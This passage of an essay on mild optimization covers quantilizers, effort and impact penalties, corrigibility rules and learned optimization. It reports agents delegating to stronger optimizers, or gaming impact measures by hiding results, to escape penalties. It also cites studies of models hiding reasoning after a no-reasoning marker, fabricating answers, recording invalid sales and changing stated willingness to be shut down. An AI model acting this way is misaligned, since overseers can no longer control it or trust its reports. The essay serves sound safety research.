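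If the best ticket so far is worth *v*, the next one beats it with probability 1 − *v*, and by (1 − *v*)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *v*)²/2. The player should stop when this is less than *c*, which means when:

*v* > 1 − √(2*c*)

With *c* = 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket above 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. The player behaves like a satisficer but maximizes expected payoff throughout, which is why the essay suggests that such mildness might be reflectively stable.

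The first ticket above 0.8 is equally likely to be any ticket in the top fifth. The agent therefore chooses just as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 would, but the quantilizer's guarantee applies only if the agent's ideas come from a trusted distribution. The equivalent *q* also shrinks as the agent improves. Once thinking becomes 100 times more efficient, *c* falls to 0.0002 and the agent keeps looking until it finds a ticket above 0.98.

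Jan Kulveit suggested a penalty for every bit-flip in the system, that is, every change of a 0 to a 1 or back. The penalty per flip would start very small and then rise steeply. The steep rise matters because an agent pursuing a large enough reward would still do an enormous amount of computation if the penalty per flip stayed constant. Kulveit listed this among many safeguards for an AI with a limited task, and did not expect it to work alone.

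In practice, a penalty on computation would probably apply to carrying out a plan as well as choosing it, because the two are hard to separate. A penalty large enough to limit how hard the agent searches for a plan could then also push it toward crude plans that need little computation. The agent might even give up if it judged the task too hard to be worth the penalty.

### Hiring a stronger optimizer

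Suppose an agent loses 0.001 for each unit of its own computation. Working out how to paint the car takes 100 units and gives a 0.99 chance of success, for a score of 0.89. Writing a short program that starts a maximizer on rented computers takes 2 units and gives a 0.9999 chance, for a score of 0.9979. A satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximizer, but this agent has a reason to build one, because doing so raises its score by about 0.11. Without the penalty, the gain would be only 0.0099, about one eleventh as much.

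The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for its helpers' computation too, but *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that this is hard to specify. The agent should be responsible for thinking that it delegates, but not for all the thinking that people will do in the future. If the agent hires a mechanic and the mechanic's thinking about the job counts, then so does an operator's thinking when answering the agent's questions, which gives the agent a reason not to ask any.

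Linsefors responded by proposing to penalize physical time, which passes whether the agent or a helper does the work, so moving computation elsewhere no longer avoids the penalty. But building a stronger optimizer still raises the agent's score if that optimizer finishes sooner, as it may. The optimizer may also keep running after T, when nothing it does affects the agent's score.

The agent's behavior after T is a problem even without helpers. An agent that isn't sure whether T has passed will act as if it hasn't, because its actions affect its score only in that case. As that case becomes less likely, the agent's behavior may become stranger. Linsefors therefore proposed a bonus for the probability that the AI is off at T. "Off" would mean that a person from the start of the task, if shown the world at T, would agree that the AI and all its helpers and successors were off. An extended version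 also requires that person to agree that the world is neither much worse nor in greater danger.

This rules out leftover helpers by definition, but it leaves the hardest part to a person's judgment. A commenter objected that something that looks harmless at T might still be dangerous. For example, the AI could alter physics data so that people later run a catastrophic experiment, believing it is safe. Another commenter suggested rewarding the agent only for what it has already achieved, so that it gains nothing from controlling the future through a helper. That removes one motive for leaving a helper running, but the agent could still use a helper to finish its task.

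Another repair relies on the penalty itself to keep the agent from finding the loophole. An agent penalized for thinking takes the first plan that is good enough. If most such plans don't involve delegation, the agent will probably choose one of those before it finds the loophole. The essay on embedded agents acknowledges that this argument is weak, because once the agent has delegated its thinking, the penalty no longer applies and the agent is no longer mild. If the chance of delegation is 0.1% at each step, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 steps is 63%. A partial escape also makes the next one more likely, so the agent could switch quite suddenly from satisficing to maximizing. Like the quantilizer's protection against delegating, this repair works only while delegation is rare.

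### Reasoning where nobody counts it

Trained language models already shift work to where it isn't counted. The evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines attempts to train such models to skip the reasoning when a question is easy. The usual method is reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a higher reward for a correct answer given without reasoning. The training program counts a response as having no reasoning if it begins with the marker that ends the reasoning part.

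Some models learned to write that marker first and then reason at length anyway. In an early stage of AutoThink, an earlier system, responses to a set of competition mathematics problems averaged 11,976 tokens when they counted as reasoning and 10,845 when they did not. The model received the bonus for brevity but saved less than a tenth of the tokens.

A single length limit for unreasoned answers helps only a little, because the plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than the reasoning for an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question at twice the average length of the final solutions the model gave when it reasoned openly, not counting the reasoning. A correct answer within the limit earned 2 points without reasoning and 1 point with it, and an unreasoned answer over the limit lost 2 points. This roughly halved token use compared with the original models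 and raised accuracy. Disguised reasoning still occurred, but in under 10% of the supposedly unreasoned answers on every test set.

The repair works because people knew where the hidden reasoning would appear and could measure it. But written reasoning is not always a good measure of effort. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the correct answer appeared in the question, disguised as a problem number. They cut off each model's reasoning at various points, forced it to answer, and checked how often the answer earned the reward. Models that used a loophole could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models that solved the task needed most of theirs. But the total length of the reasoning changed in similar ways for both.

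These results suggest that an effort penalty could favor exploits. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a penalty, but in their experiments cheating took less work than solving the problem. In one coding task, the reward program accepted any solution that contained the word "else", and the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning. A penalty on tokens would also have rewarded the model for skipping the reasoning.

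### Training for speed

A "speed prior" is a training penalty that favors models that solve their training tasks with as little computation as possible. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, some alignment researchers have hoped that this would rule out deceptive models, which behave well in training for the sake of some other goal. Deception should take extra computation, just as a worker who also considers how the job might help them replace their boss has more to think about than one who only does the job. With a tight enough limit, a model might have no computation to spare for scheming.

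The penalty's effect depends on what it counts. If it counts the most steps the model takes on any input, the model can use the spare steps on easier inputs for something else, such as scheming. Counting the average number of steps removes most of this spare computation. But a model with memory could still spread its scheming over many tasks, storing a little of the work each time.

The main objection is that the model may outsource work internally. When the range of tasks is wide enough, the fastest solution may be to search for a suitable procedure for each new task. The penalty ensures that this search is fast, but the procedures it finds may still be slow. A quick search may well settle on simple procedures, which could be deceptive. Researchers use the term "forwarding" for the property that a fast search finds fast procedures. The proposals in the 2022 review did not achieve it. The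 review's arguments are mostly informal, and its author warns that they may not carry over from abstract models of computation to neural networks.

### Do shorter reasoning budgets only make answers worse?

Developers now train some models to work at several effort levels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes training with a penalty on each reasoning token. The penalty shrinks as the effort level rises, and there is no hard limit on tokens. Users can then choose how much the model reasons.

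An effort setting can affect different things in different tasks. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, higher effort made agents write more at each turn but hardly changed the number of turns. On a benchmark of software repairs, it also made them take more turns. A limit on reasoning might therefore reduce only how much an agent thinks, or it might also reduce what the agent does.

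Hard caps can be worse than no reasoning at all. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a model's accuracy on a test of questions with images:

| Token limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

The drop at 1,024 probably occurs because the cap interrupts the model before it has finished. Training penalties avoid that but can also lower accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) used a soft budget, which penalizes a model only for reasoning beyond a set length. With a budget of 512 tokens, the model reasoned about half as much and was right on 52.9% of paired decision problems. Without any penalty it was right on 61.7%, but its reasoning was 40% longer, and about a third of its attempts hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing.

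Extra reasoning helps less at the highest effort settings. *GIM* (2026) found that raising effort from low to high improved some models by about as much as the gap between two leading models. Going from high to the highest setting made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 Pro. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that maximum effort lowered accuracy in some cases, including GPT-5.2 on a coding test.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning hurts. In one, a model had to count the fruits, given an apple and an orange, but the question also contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with more. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, which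 did predict grades. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were much less informative. Adding a few worked examples largely corrected this.

The grades result resembles a Goodhart failure, since longer reasoning led the model toward a worse proxy. But the researchers built these tasks to find such failures, and the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. The results show only that less reasoning is sometimes better.

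Gema and colleagues also asked models safety questions, such as whether they would mind being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers expressing willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. All of the questions measured models' answers rather than their behavior.

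### Does less reasoning mean less exploitation?

The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which presents eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to complete several written tasks, but one of the task files is empty. The grading program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by making up an answer for the empty file. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

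The researchers compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens and high effort meant 16,000. All six models exploited the flaws more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models.

This is some support for limiting effort, but the pattern isn't consistent. The two Claude models exploited the flaws most, or tied for most, with reasoning turned off. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales task, for instance, more reasoning made the Claude models more honest but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had expected that reasoning could either increase or reduce exploitation, because it may help a model find an exploit but may also give it time to reconsider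 a bad first impulse.

Evidence from models' internal activity is just as mixed. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models trained partly on examples of cheating. Asking the Llama and Falcon models to reason step by step increased the internal activity associated with cheating, but the effect was weaker or reversed in the Qwen models.

A lower reasoning budget therefore tends to make answers worse on hard tasks, and reduces exploitation only slightly and unreliably. The two effects are difficult to compare because the studies of accuracy and exploitation used different tasks and models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately made their exploits easy enough for weak models to find. Low effort might do more to prevent exploits that take ingenuity, which worry advocates of mild optimization most.

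How a model was trained mattered more than how long it reasoned. In four pairs of models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the versions without this training had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

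Giving models an acceptable way to stop also helped in some cases. When the researchers told them to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers for the empty file fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well in the coding settings, where models could give up on a problem but often wrote code to satisfy a faulty test instead.

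## How does limiting optimization differ from limiting side effects?

An agent that makes little effort can still do great damage, so some designers try to limit the damage directly with an impact measure, a penalty on how much the agent changes the world beyond its task. As Yudkowsky explained on Arbital, the hope is that big changes are much simpler to identify than bad ones, since which changes are bad depends on everything people value. An agent that avoids all big side effects will also avoid the big bad ones.

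### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the agent this objective:

U = u − μR

Here u scores performance on the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. An upper limit on u ensures that no gain on the task can make up for an enormous impact.

R compares the actual world with one in which the AI was never switched on. To make this precise, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the AI's start signal crosses an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. The AI predicts the future given that the signal got through and given that it was blocked, then measures the difference between the two predictions.

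The two futures always differ in some way, since moving a single atom affects everything that comes later. One proposal is to describe the world only by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is a complete list of their values, then:

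R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

Taken literally, this formula is too lenient. Suppose the variables are 100 fair coin tosses, so each list has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An AI that fixed the results of half of them would raise the probability of some lists to only 2⁻⁵⁰, so R would be below 10⁻¹⁵. Adding up the differences over all lists would detect this change. KL divergence doesn't work here because a future in which the signal got through is impossible if the signal failed, which makes the divergence infinite.

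Designers also have to keep the agent useful. They could start with a μ so high that the agent does nothing and gradually lower it, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also suggest splitting a task between two AIs. For example, to aim a laser at an asteroid and deflect it, each AI computes one of the two coordinates. Each considers only the case in which the other is off and the laser misses, so it counts its own answer as having little impact, but the two answers together deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

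A more basic problem is that the penalty also covers effects that people want. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds a house. The penalty discourages it from tearing down nearby houses for materials, but it also counts the effects of the owner living in the new house for years, such as changes to their career and the local economy. The AI can therefore lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the owner out.

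Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever the finished house causes from the limit on side effects. But a house with a bad design may collapse, and the exemption would cover that too, so the AI would still have to ask people about some effects. Similarly, painting a car pink causes people to notice it, but if the paint contains self-replicating machines, painting the car also causes them to spread. If designers separate these effects by asking which ones people would like, they again have to specify human values.

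### Why a low-impact maximizer finds flaws in the measure

An agent that maximizes u − μR is still a maximizer. As Yudkowsky points out on Arbital, it would try as hard as possible to reduce its impact to zero, whereas a mild agent would stop once its impact was fairly low.

Suppose that painting a car by hand and stopping has a 0.99 chance of success and a measured impact of 0.01, because the neighbors notice the car and talk about it. Painting the car and then locking it away for good has the same chance of success but an impact of only 0.001. With μ = 1, the scores are 0.98 and 0.989, so the agent locks the car away.

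A higher μ doesn't help. At μ = 100, painting the car and stopping scores −0.01, which is worse than doing nothing, while painting it and locking it away scores 0.89. If the designers start with a very high μ and lower it, the agent will lock away the first car it paints, and nobody will ever see it.

Yudkowsky's reference page *low impact* describes more drastic strategies. An AI that cures cancer might kill people to keep the death rate where it would otherwise have been. It might also alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to hold everything else in its expected state.

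An impact measure can also stop working because every action already gets the maximum score. Weather is chaotic, so any action eventually moves nearly all the air molecules in the atmosphere. If the measure counts each molecule, an AI gets no extra penalty for steering a hurricane. A weak AI with a simple model of the world wouldn't realize this, so it might show restraint in tests but lose that restraint as it learned more.

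These examples don't prove that a good measure is impossible, and Yudkowsky hoped that low impact might have a simple core. A commenter doubted this and preferred to train the AI to predict which changes people would call problematic. An AI that can recognize big changes could at least learn that, say, 1% of them matter, and be suitably careful with all of them. Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of warnings. A team of ten who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day would miss a catastrophe that the AI ranked 1,000th on its list.

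Maximizing has the advantage of reflective stability, since the penalty is part of what the agent maximizes. Yudkowsky sees no obvious problem with this except when there are two AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein are less sure, because the agent calculates R from its own probability estimates and might modify the part of itself that makes them.

### Do later impact measures assume a maximizer?

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced a later measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in what the agent *could* achieve. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which don't have to be related to the task. For each goal *i*, the agent estimates how well it could do from now on if its next step were action *a*, written Qᵢ(*a*), and how well it could do if its next step were to do nothing. The penalty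 is:

Σ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

For example, suppose the values for three goals are 5, 5 and 10 if the agent does nothing, and 5, 8 and 6 if it acts. The penalty is (0 + 3 + 4)/20 = 0.35. *Low impact agency* (2023) observes that counting gains as well as losses gives the agent a reason not to gather power or improve itself.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) assumes a maximizer, because the agent takes the action with the highest reward minus penalty. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* requires that a measure leave an advanced agent "no clever strategy" for evading it, which is much easier to achieve if the agent doesn't search for one. An agent might evade AUP by building a helper, because the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. If the helper pursued the task without restraint but left those abilities unchanged, the agent could then do nothing forever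 and incur no penalty.

Measuring an agent's impact against a world in which it does nothing has a related problem when there are several agents. Armstrong noticed that two AIs with the same job can both rate their own impact as almost zero if each would take over when the other stopped. The research agenda *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) still treats protecting people's ability to intervene across many agents as work to be done.

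Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AUP-style penalty so much weight that task reward cannot outweigh it. Terms for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth rank higher still. In a model with a single decision, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum satisfies all four. For an agent that only approximates this, the probability of a violation is at most:

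C · (shortfall from the best plan + 4 · largest error in the learned objective)

C depends on how far apart the designers set the weights. Both terms in the bracket cause problems for mild optimization. A mild agent deliberately falls short of the best plan, which weakens the guarantee. The error must also be small for *every* possible course of events, including the extreme ones where a learned objective is least reliable.

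*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested a penalty modeled on AUP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text-based adventure games, choosing from about five actions at each step. Five overseers, all running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action for qualities such as honesty and harm prevention. The penalty grew with the difference between an action's scores and those of the option with the fewest ethical violations. The system raised the penalty's weight after an avoidable violation and lowered it otherwise, to keep violations near a target rate.

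| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the option with the fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

In the first game, the loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no clear loss of reward. In the second, every target reduced the reward by at least a fifth. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP, which has a fixed weight, in a simulated grid where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter. Ordinary AUP caused harm at nearly the same rate but earned less reward (62 against 70). In one winter run, the AUP agent stood still for 33 steps in a row although there was little wildlife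 to harm.

Choosing the best of five actions is very weak optimization, so the games hardly test whether a much stronger search would find a flaw in the penalty. Overman and Bayati also say that their method, which controls a long-run rate, is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### When an easy plan has enormous effects

A mild agent can fail in the opposite way, because mildness limits how hard the agent searches for a plan, not what the plan does. Suppose a company's painting robots take typed commands, and a command without a serial number applies to all ten million cars it has sold. Someone who wants one pink car can look up its number, or leave the number out and have every car painted pink. An agent that makes little effort may well leave it out, and a penalty on effort would encourage that. A quantilizer's bound gives some protection, but it doesn't rule out this sort of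 mistake, because people make it too.

### Narrowing what counts as success

Neither an impact measure nor mildness helps much if the agent has the wrong idea of its task. Conservative concepts, which leave out strange edge cases, are meant to prevent that. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The designers would prefer a fairly average one, but the concept can't be as narrow as possible either. An AI that accepted only the 10,000 screwdrivers it had seen could never make another, because it couldn't copy any of them exactly.

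Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to illustrate the balance between a simple rule and a narrow one. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is almost as simple and includes far fewer numbers.

A conservative concept means designers don't have to foresee every danger. If the AI learned the simplest concept of a burrito, they might have to show it one burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, another with ricin, and so on. With a conservative one, they would mainly show it good burritos and hope its rule was narrow enough to exclude all the poisons. Similarly, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than assemble a burrito with nanotechnology.

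A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems objected that this restriction would put an agent at a significant disadvantage to one without it. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative" describes a single well-defined property.

### One task, four agents

The following made-up example shows what each limit contributes when the task is to get one pink car.

| Plan | Share of people who would choose it | Chance of at least one pink car | Measured impact |
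|---|---|---|---|
| Paint one car by hand and stop | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Paint it, then add cameras and a guard | 0.09% | 0.9999 | 0.05 |
| Send the command without a serial number | 0.9% | 0.999 | 100 million |
| Paint it, then lock it away for good | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The agent with only a capped goal maximizes the chance of at least one pink car. The agent with only an impact penalty maximizes the expected number of pink cars minus the measured impact. The agent with only mild optimization is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that ranks plans by the expected number of pink cars. The agent with all three limits is also a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, but it ranks plans by the chance of at least one pink car minus the measured impact.

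| Agent | What it does | Failure left open |
|---|---|---|
| Capped goal only | Adds the cameras and the guard | Endless effort to make success more certain |
| Low impact only | Locks the car away | Strange ways of lowering the measured impact |
| Mild only | Paints by hand 90% of the time, sends the command 9% of the time and adds the guard 1% of the time | Easy plans with enormous effects |
| All three | Paints by hand 99.9% of the time and locks the car away 0.1% of the time | Common plans whose harm the measure misses, and a wrong idea of what a pink car is |

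The cap also makes it harder for the goal to outweigh the impact penalty. The low-impact agent rejects the command only because an impact of 100 million outweighs ten million pink cars. If the impact had been measured at five million, the agent would have sent the command. With a capped goal, the cars could never be worth more than 1 point.

The combined agent could still satisfy its objective with a white car under pink light, if its learned concept of a pink car included that. A conservative concept would address this failure, but it wouldn't address unrecognized harm from a common plan.

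### Do the limits fail independently?

Taylor and colleagues concluded that a "conservative, low-impact, mildly-optimizing" superintelligence would be much easier to use safely than one that literally maximizes an objective. The case for combining these three limits is strongest if they fail independently. In that case, if each limit lets through one harmful plan in 100, only one in a million gets past all three. But if one harmful plan in 1,000 has some feature that defeats all three, about one in 1,000 gets through.

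Some of the errors are probably unrelated. Arbital considers an impact measure with a loophole that permits turning all matter within reach into pink cars. A conservative planner would still reject taking stars apart for material, because nobody makes cars that way. In the reverse case, the command to the painting robots may look like an ordinary way to get a car painted, but even a crude impact measure would detect ten million pink cars.

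Strong optimization would remove much of this independence, because a maximizer selects for plans that get past every limit at once. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but looks both conservative and low-impact. An agent that searches ten million plans will find about ten, and will choose one if it has the highest score. An agent that considers only 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding even one. The other two limits are therefore less reliable when mildness fails. Arbital makes the same point about conservatism, that a powerful optimizer might find a dangerous case even within a simple, narrow concept.

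Conservative planning can support mildness in return. If the agent considers handing the job to a maximizer, a conservative planner would flag that step, provided it is unusual.

All three limits also depend on the same model of the world, which the agent uses to predict its impact, judge whether a car or a plan is ordinary, and rank its options. Suppose the most popular paint gives off a poison that neither the agent nor its designers know about. Using that paint takes no cleverness, has a small predicted impact and matches every example the agent has seen, so none of the limits stops the agent from using it. Overman and Bayati's experiment has a similar weakness because all five overseers run on the same model, so they may all miss a harm that the model fails to recognize.

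## Should the limit apply to an agent's reasoning as well as its actions?

A quantilizer picks its final action at random, but it may do a great deal of searching first. It has to interpret its camera images, recall facts about paint, think of plans, and perhaps write a small program to compare them. Yudkowsky pointed out on Arbital that at many such steps, taking the top-ranked result is just as easy as taking a random good one. An agent could therefore act mildly while still maximizing in its reasoning.

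### When only the last step is mild

| Step | What the agent searches | Maximizing version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ways to paint the car | Take the plan with the highest score | Take a random plan from the top tenth of a trusted set |
| Forming a hypothesis | Explanations for paint that won't dry | Search until no other explanation fits better | Stop at one that fits well |
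| Looking up a memory | Everything it knows about paint | Retrieve the fact that raises the score most | Retrieve one of several relevant facts |
| Writing a sub-program | Programs that compare paint shops | Take the program with the best results, however it gets them | Take a short, ordinary program that works |

In the earlier example, one plan in a million does 10,000 units of hidden harm. Even if the harmful plans score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that draws from people's plans keeps the expected harm to at most 1 unit.

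Now suppose the designers find people's plans too weak and add a planner that produces 10,000 candidates, each the best of a million draws from the trusted distribution. The agent ranks the candidates and picks one of the best 100 at random, so its final action still comes from the "top 1%". But a million draws include at least one harmful plan about 63% of the time, so about 6,300 of the candidates are harmful, and they take all of the top 100 places. The agent does 10,000 units of harm every time, as a maximizer would.

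The quantilizer's bound still holds relative to the candidates, but nearly all of the candidates are now extreme plans, so the bound no longer holds relative to ordinary human behavior. The planner can make a plan a million times as likely as it is among people, and the quantilizer can then make it another 100 times as likely, for a combined factor of 100 million. The factors also multiply when the inner steps are milder, as they do when an agent quantilizes each action in a long sequence.

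The bound holds for any ranking of the trusted plans, even a bad one. An agent can therefore search without limit for the best explanation of why paint won't dry, provided the answer affects only that ranking. The bound fails when a search supplies the plans themselves, and it doesn't cover a search that affects the world while it runs, such as a sub-program that starts other programs.

One argument for limiting only an agent's actions is that if they stay close to a trusted distribution, it doesn't matter how the agent thought of them. People sometimes search hard for plans too, and a distribution of human actions already includes the results. But designers can check a trained system's actions only in the situations they test, and a system that searches hard internally may act differently in others.

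### Yudkowsky's rules for the inner steps

Yudkowsky's requirement that outsourced optimization count toward an agent's limit also covers optimizers that arise inside the agent. In 2016, he doubted that the machine learning of the time or any toy problem could show this happening. He expected progress to come mainly from mathematics about agents with unlimited computing power.

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of principles of corrigibility, roughly the property of not resisting correction or shutdown. The list is part of an online novel in which the people of an invented world work out how they would build a limited AI if they ever had to do it quickly. Several of the principles apply to every step of the AI's thinking. Under the mild optimization principle, every part of the system stops once it finds an adequate solution instead of searching for the best one. A related rule sets limits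 in advance, so that a part lists ten members of a category instead of all of them, or thinks about a strategy for no more than five minutes.

The rule on mild optimization has an exception for small, formal problems that the programmers fixed in advance. Finding the shortest route through a fixed table of 20 streets would probably qualify. The exception would not cover finding the most persuasive thing to say to a shopkeeper, because the system has to learn its model of shopkeepers, and a hard search could find the places where that model is wrong.

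Another principle limits the range of utilities and probabilities. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the system's ordinary work should use most of that range. The system should also ignore possibilities less likely than about one in a million, and report an error if one of them still seems important.

Ordinary plans should span most of the scoring range, so that a tiny chance of a bizarre outcome doesn't decide between them. Suppose ordinary plans all score between 0.500000 and 0.500001, while some bizarre outcome scores 1. A one in 500,000 chance of that outcome adds about as much to a plan's expected score as the entire difference between the best and worst ordinary plans. If ordinary plans score between 0.1 and 0.9, the same chance hardly affects the choice.

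The list allows more reasoning in parts of the agent that only answer yes-or-no safety questions, such as whether a plan has long-range effects. Their answers set off warnings but don't guide the search for plans, so the planner can't optimize against them.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's request for similar lists thought that listing desirable behavior was the wrong level of abstraction, and asked how a system could be built or run to produce it. This is a serious objection for today's systems, because the rules assume that programmers write each reasoning step, and nobody writes those steps in a trained network.

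### Danger without an agent that wants anything

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that the danger comes from strongly optimized outputs, whether or not the system that produces them has goals. The essay tells a story about a language model with no goals and no memory between answers. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

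The user in the story doesn't run this program. In the essay's account of what might happen if the user did, some of the model's answers improve the program that is calling it, and the result is a self-improving system that pursues paperclips.

The model suggested a program that tries many ideas at once because training had made it good at answering questions, and such a program is a good answer. Nothing in the model aimed at this. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can suggest using a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a factory, the model may help invent self-replicating machines. On this argument, removing a system's goals is not enough. Even a model that does no searching of its own could need a limit on how strongly optimized its answers are, because the search already happened during training.

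A commenter on the essay called it an intuition dressed up as an argument, and rejected the idea that agency and optimization power are independent. The story partly supports this objection, since most of the danger arises once somebody runs the program and so creates an agent. The essay concedes that it is easier to hold back when no agent is involved. But relying on a person to read the code and decline to run it is a weaker safeguard now that coding agents run the programs they write.

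### Searches that training creates

A trained network might also run a search that nobody intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for a network that scores well. Learned optimization occurs when the network it finds is also an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

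Their paper includes a simple model of when this would happen. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own behavior. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) of those bits. The total optimization in each situation is then:

(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*

Suppose training must use 50 bits of optimization to give a network one bit of internal search, which improves its behavior by one bit in every situation. With 10 situations, training could instead use those 50 bits to improve the network's behavior in each by 5 bits, so ready-made rules are better. With 1,000 situations, the same 50 bits would add only 0.05 bits to each, so internal search is better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this model makes questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, internal search is most likely to arise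 from training on the varied tasks that people want general-purpose AI to do.

Training that favors short descriptions may also favor search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, although such penalties have their own problems.

A mild training objective need not produce a network that searches mildly, because reward usually depends only on what the network does. Suppose the designers give full reward to any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, and nothing extra for a higher chance. A network that takes the first adequate plan and one that searches for the plan with the highest chance would both get full reward. The two may behave alike while all the available plans are ordinary, but with better tools or more time, the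 second could find an extreme plan. Hubinger and colleagues warn that safety properties of the training process may not carry over to the optimizer it produces.

### A search inside a puzzle-solving network

Hubinger and colleagues made theoretical arguments and chose not to give concrete cases, because they expected learned optimization mainly in more advanced systems. The clearest case since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

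Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of its rules. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated their consequences and acted on them. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push each box.

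The researchers then edited that activity in 200 levels where a box could take a short or a long route. The network normally took the short one. Editing its last layer made it take the long one 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for edits in random directions. The network's plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the extra time to search.

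*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the network's planning method. The network stores its planned moves as a map of the board in 59 channels, which the paper calls path channels. Erasing the contents of these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes those that run into obstacles. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other, which approximates taking the maximum.

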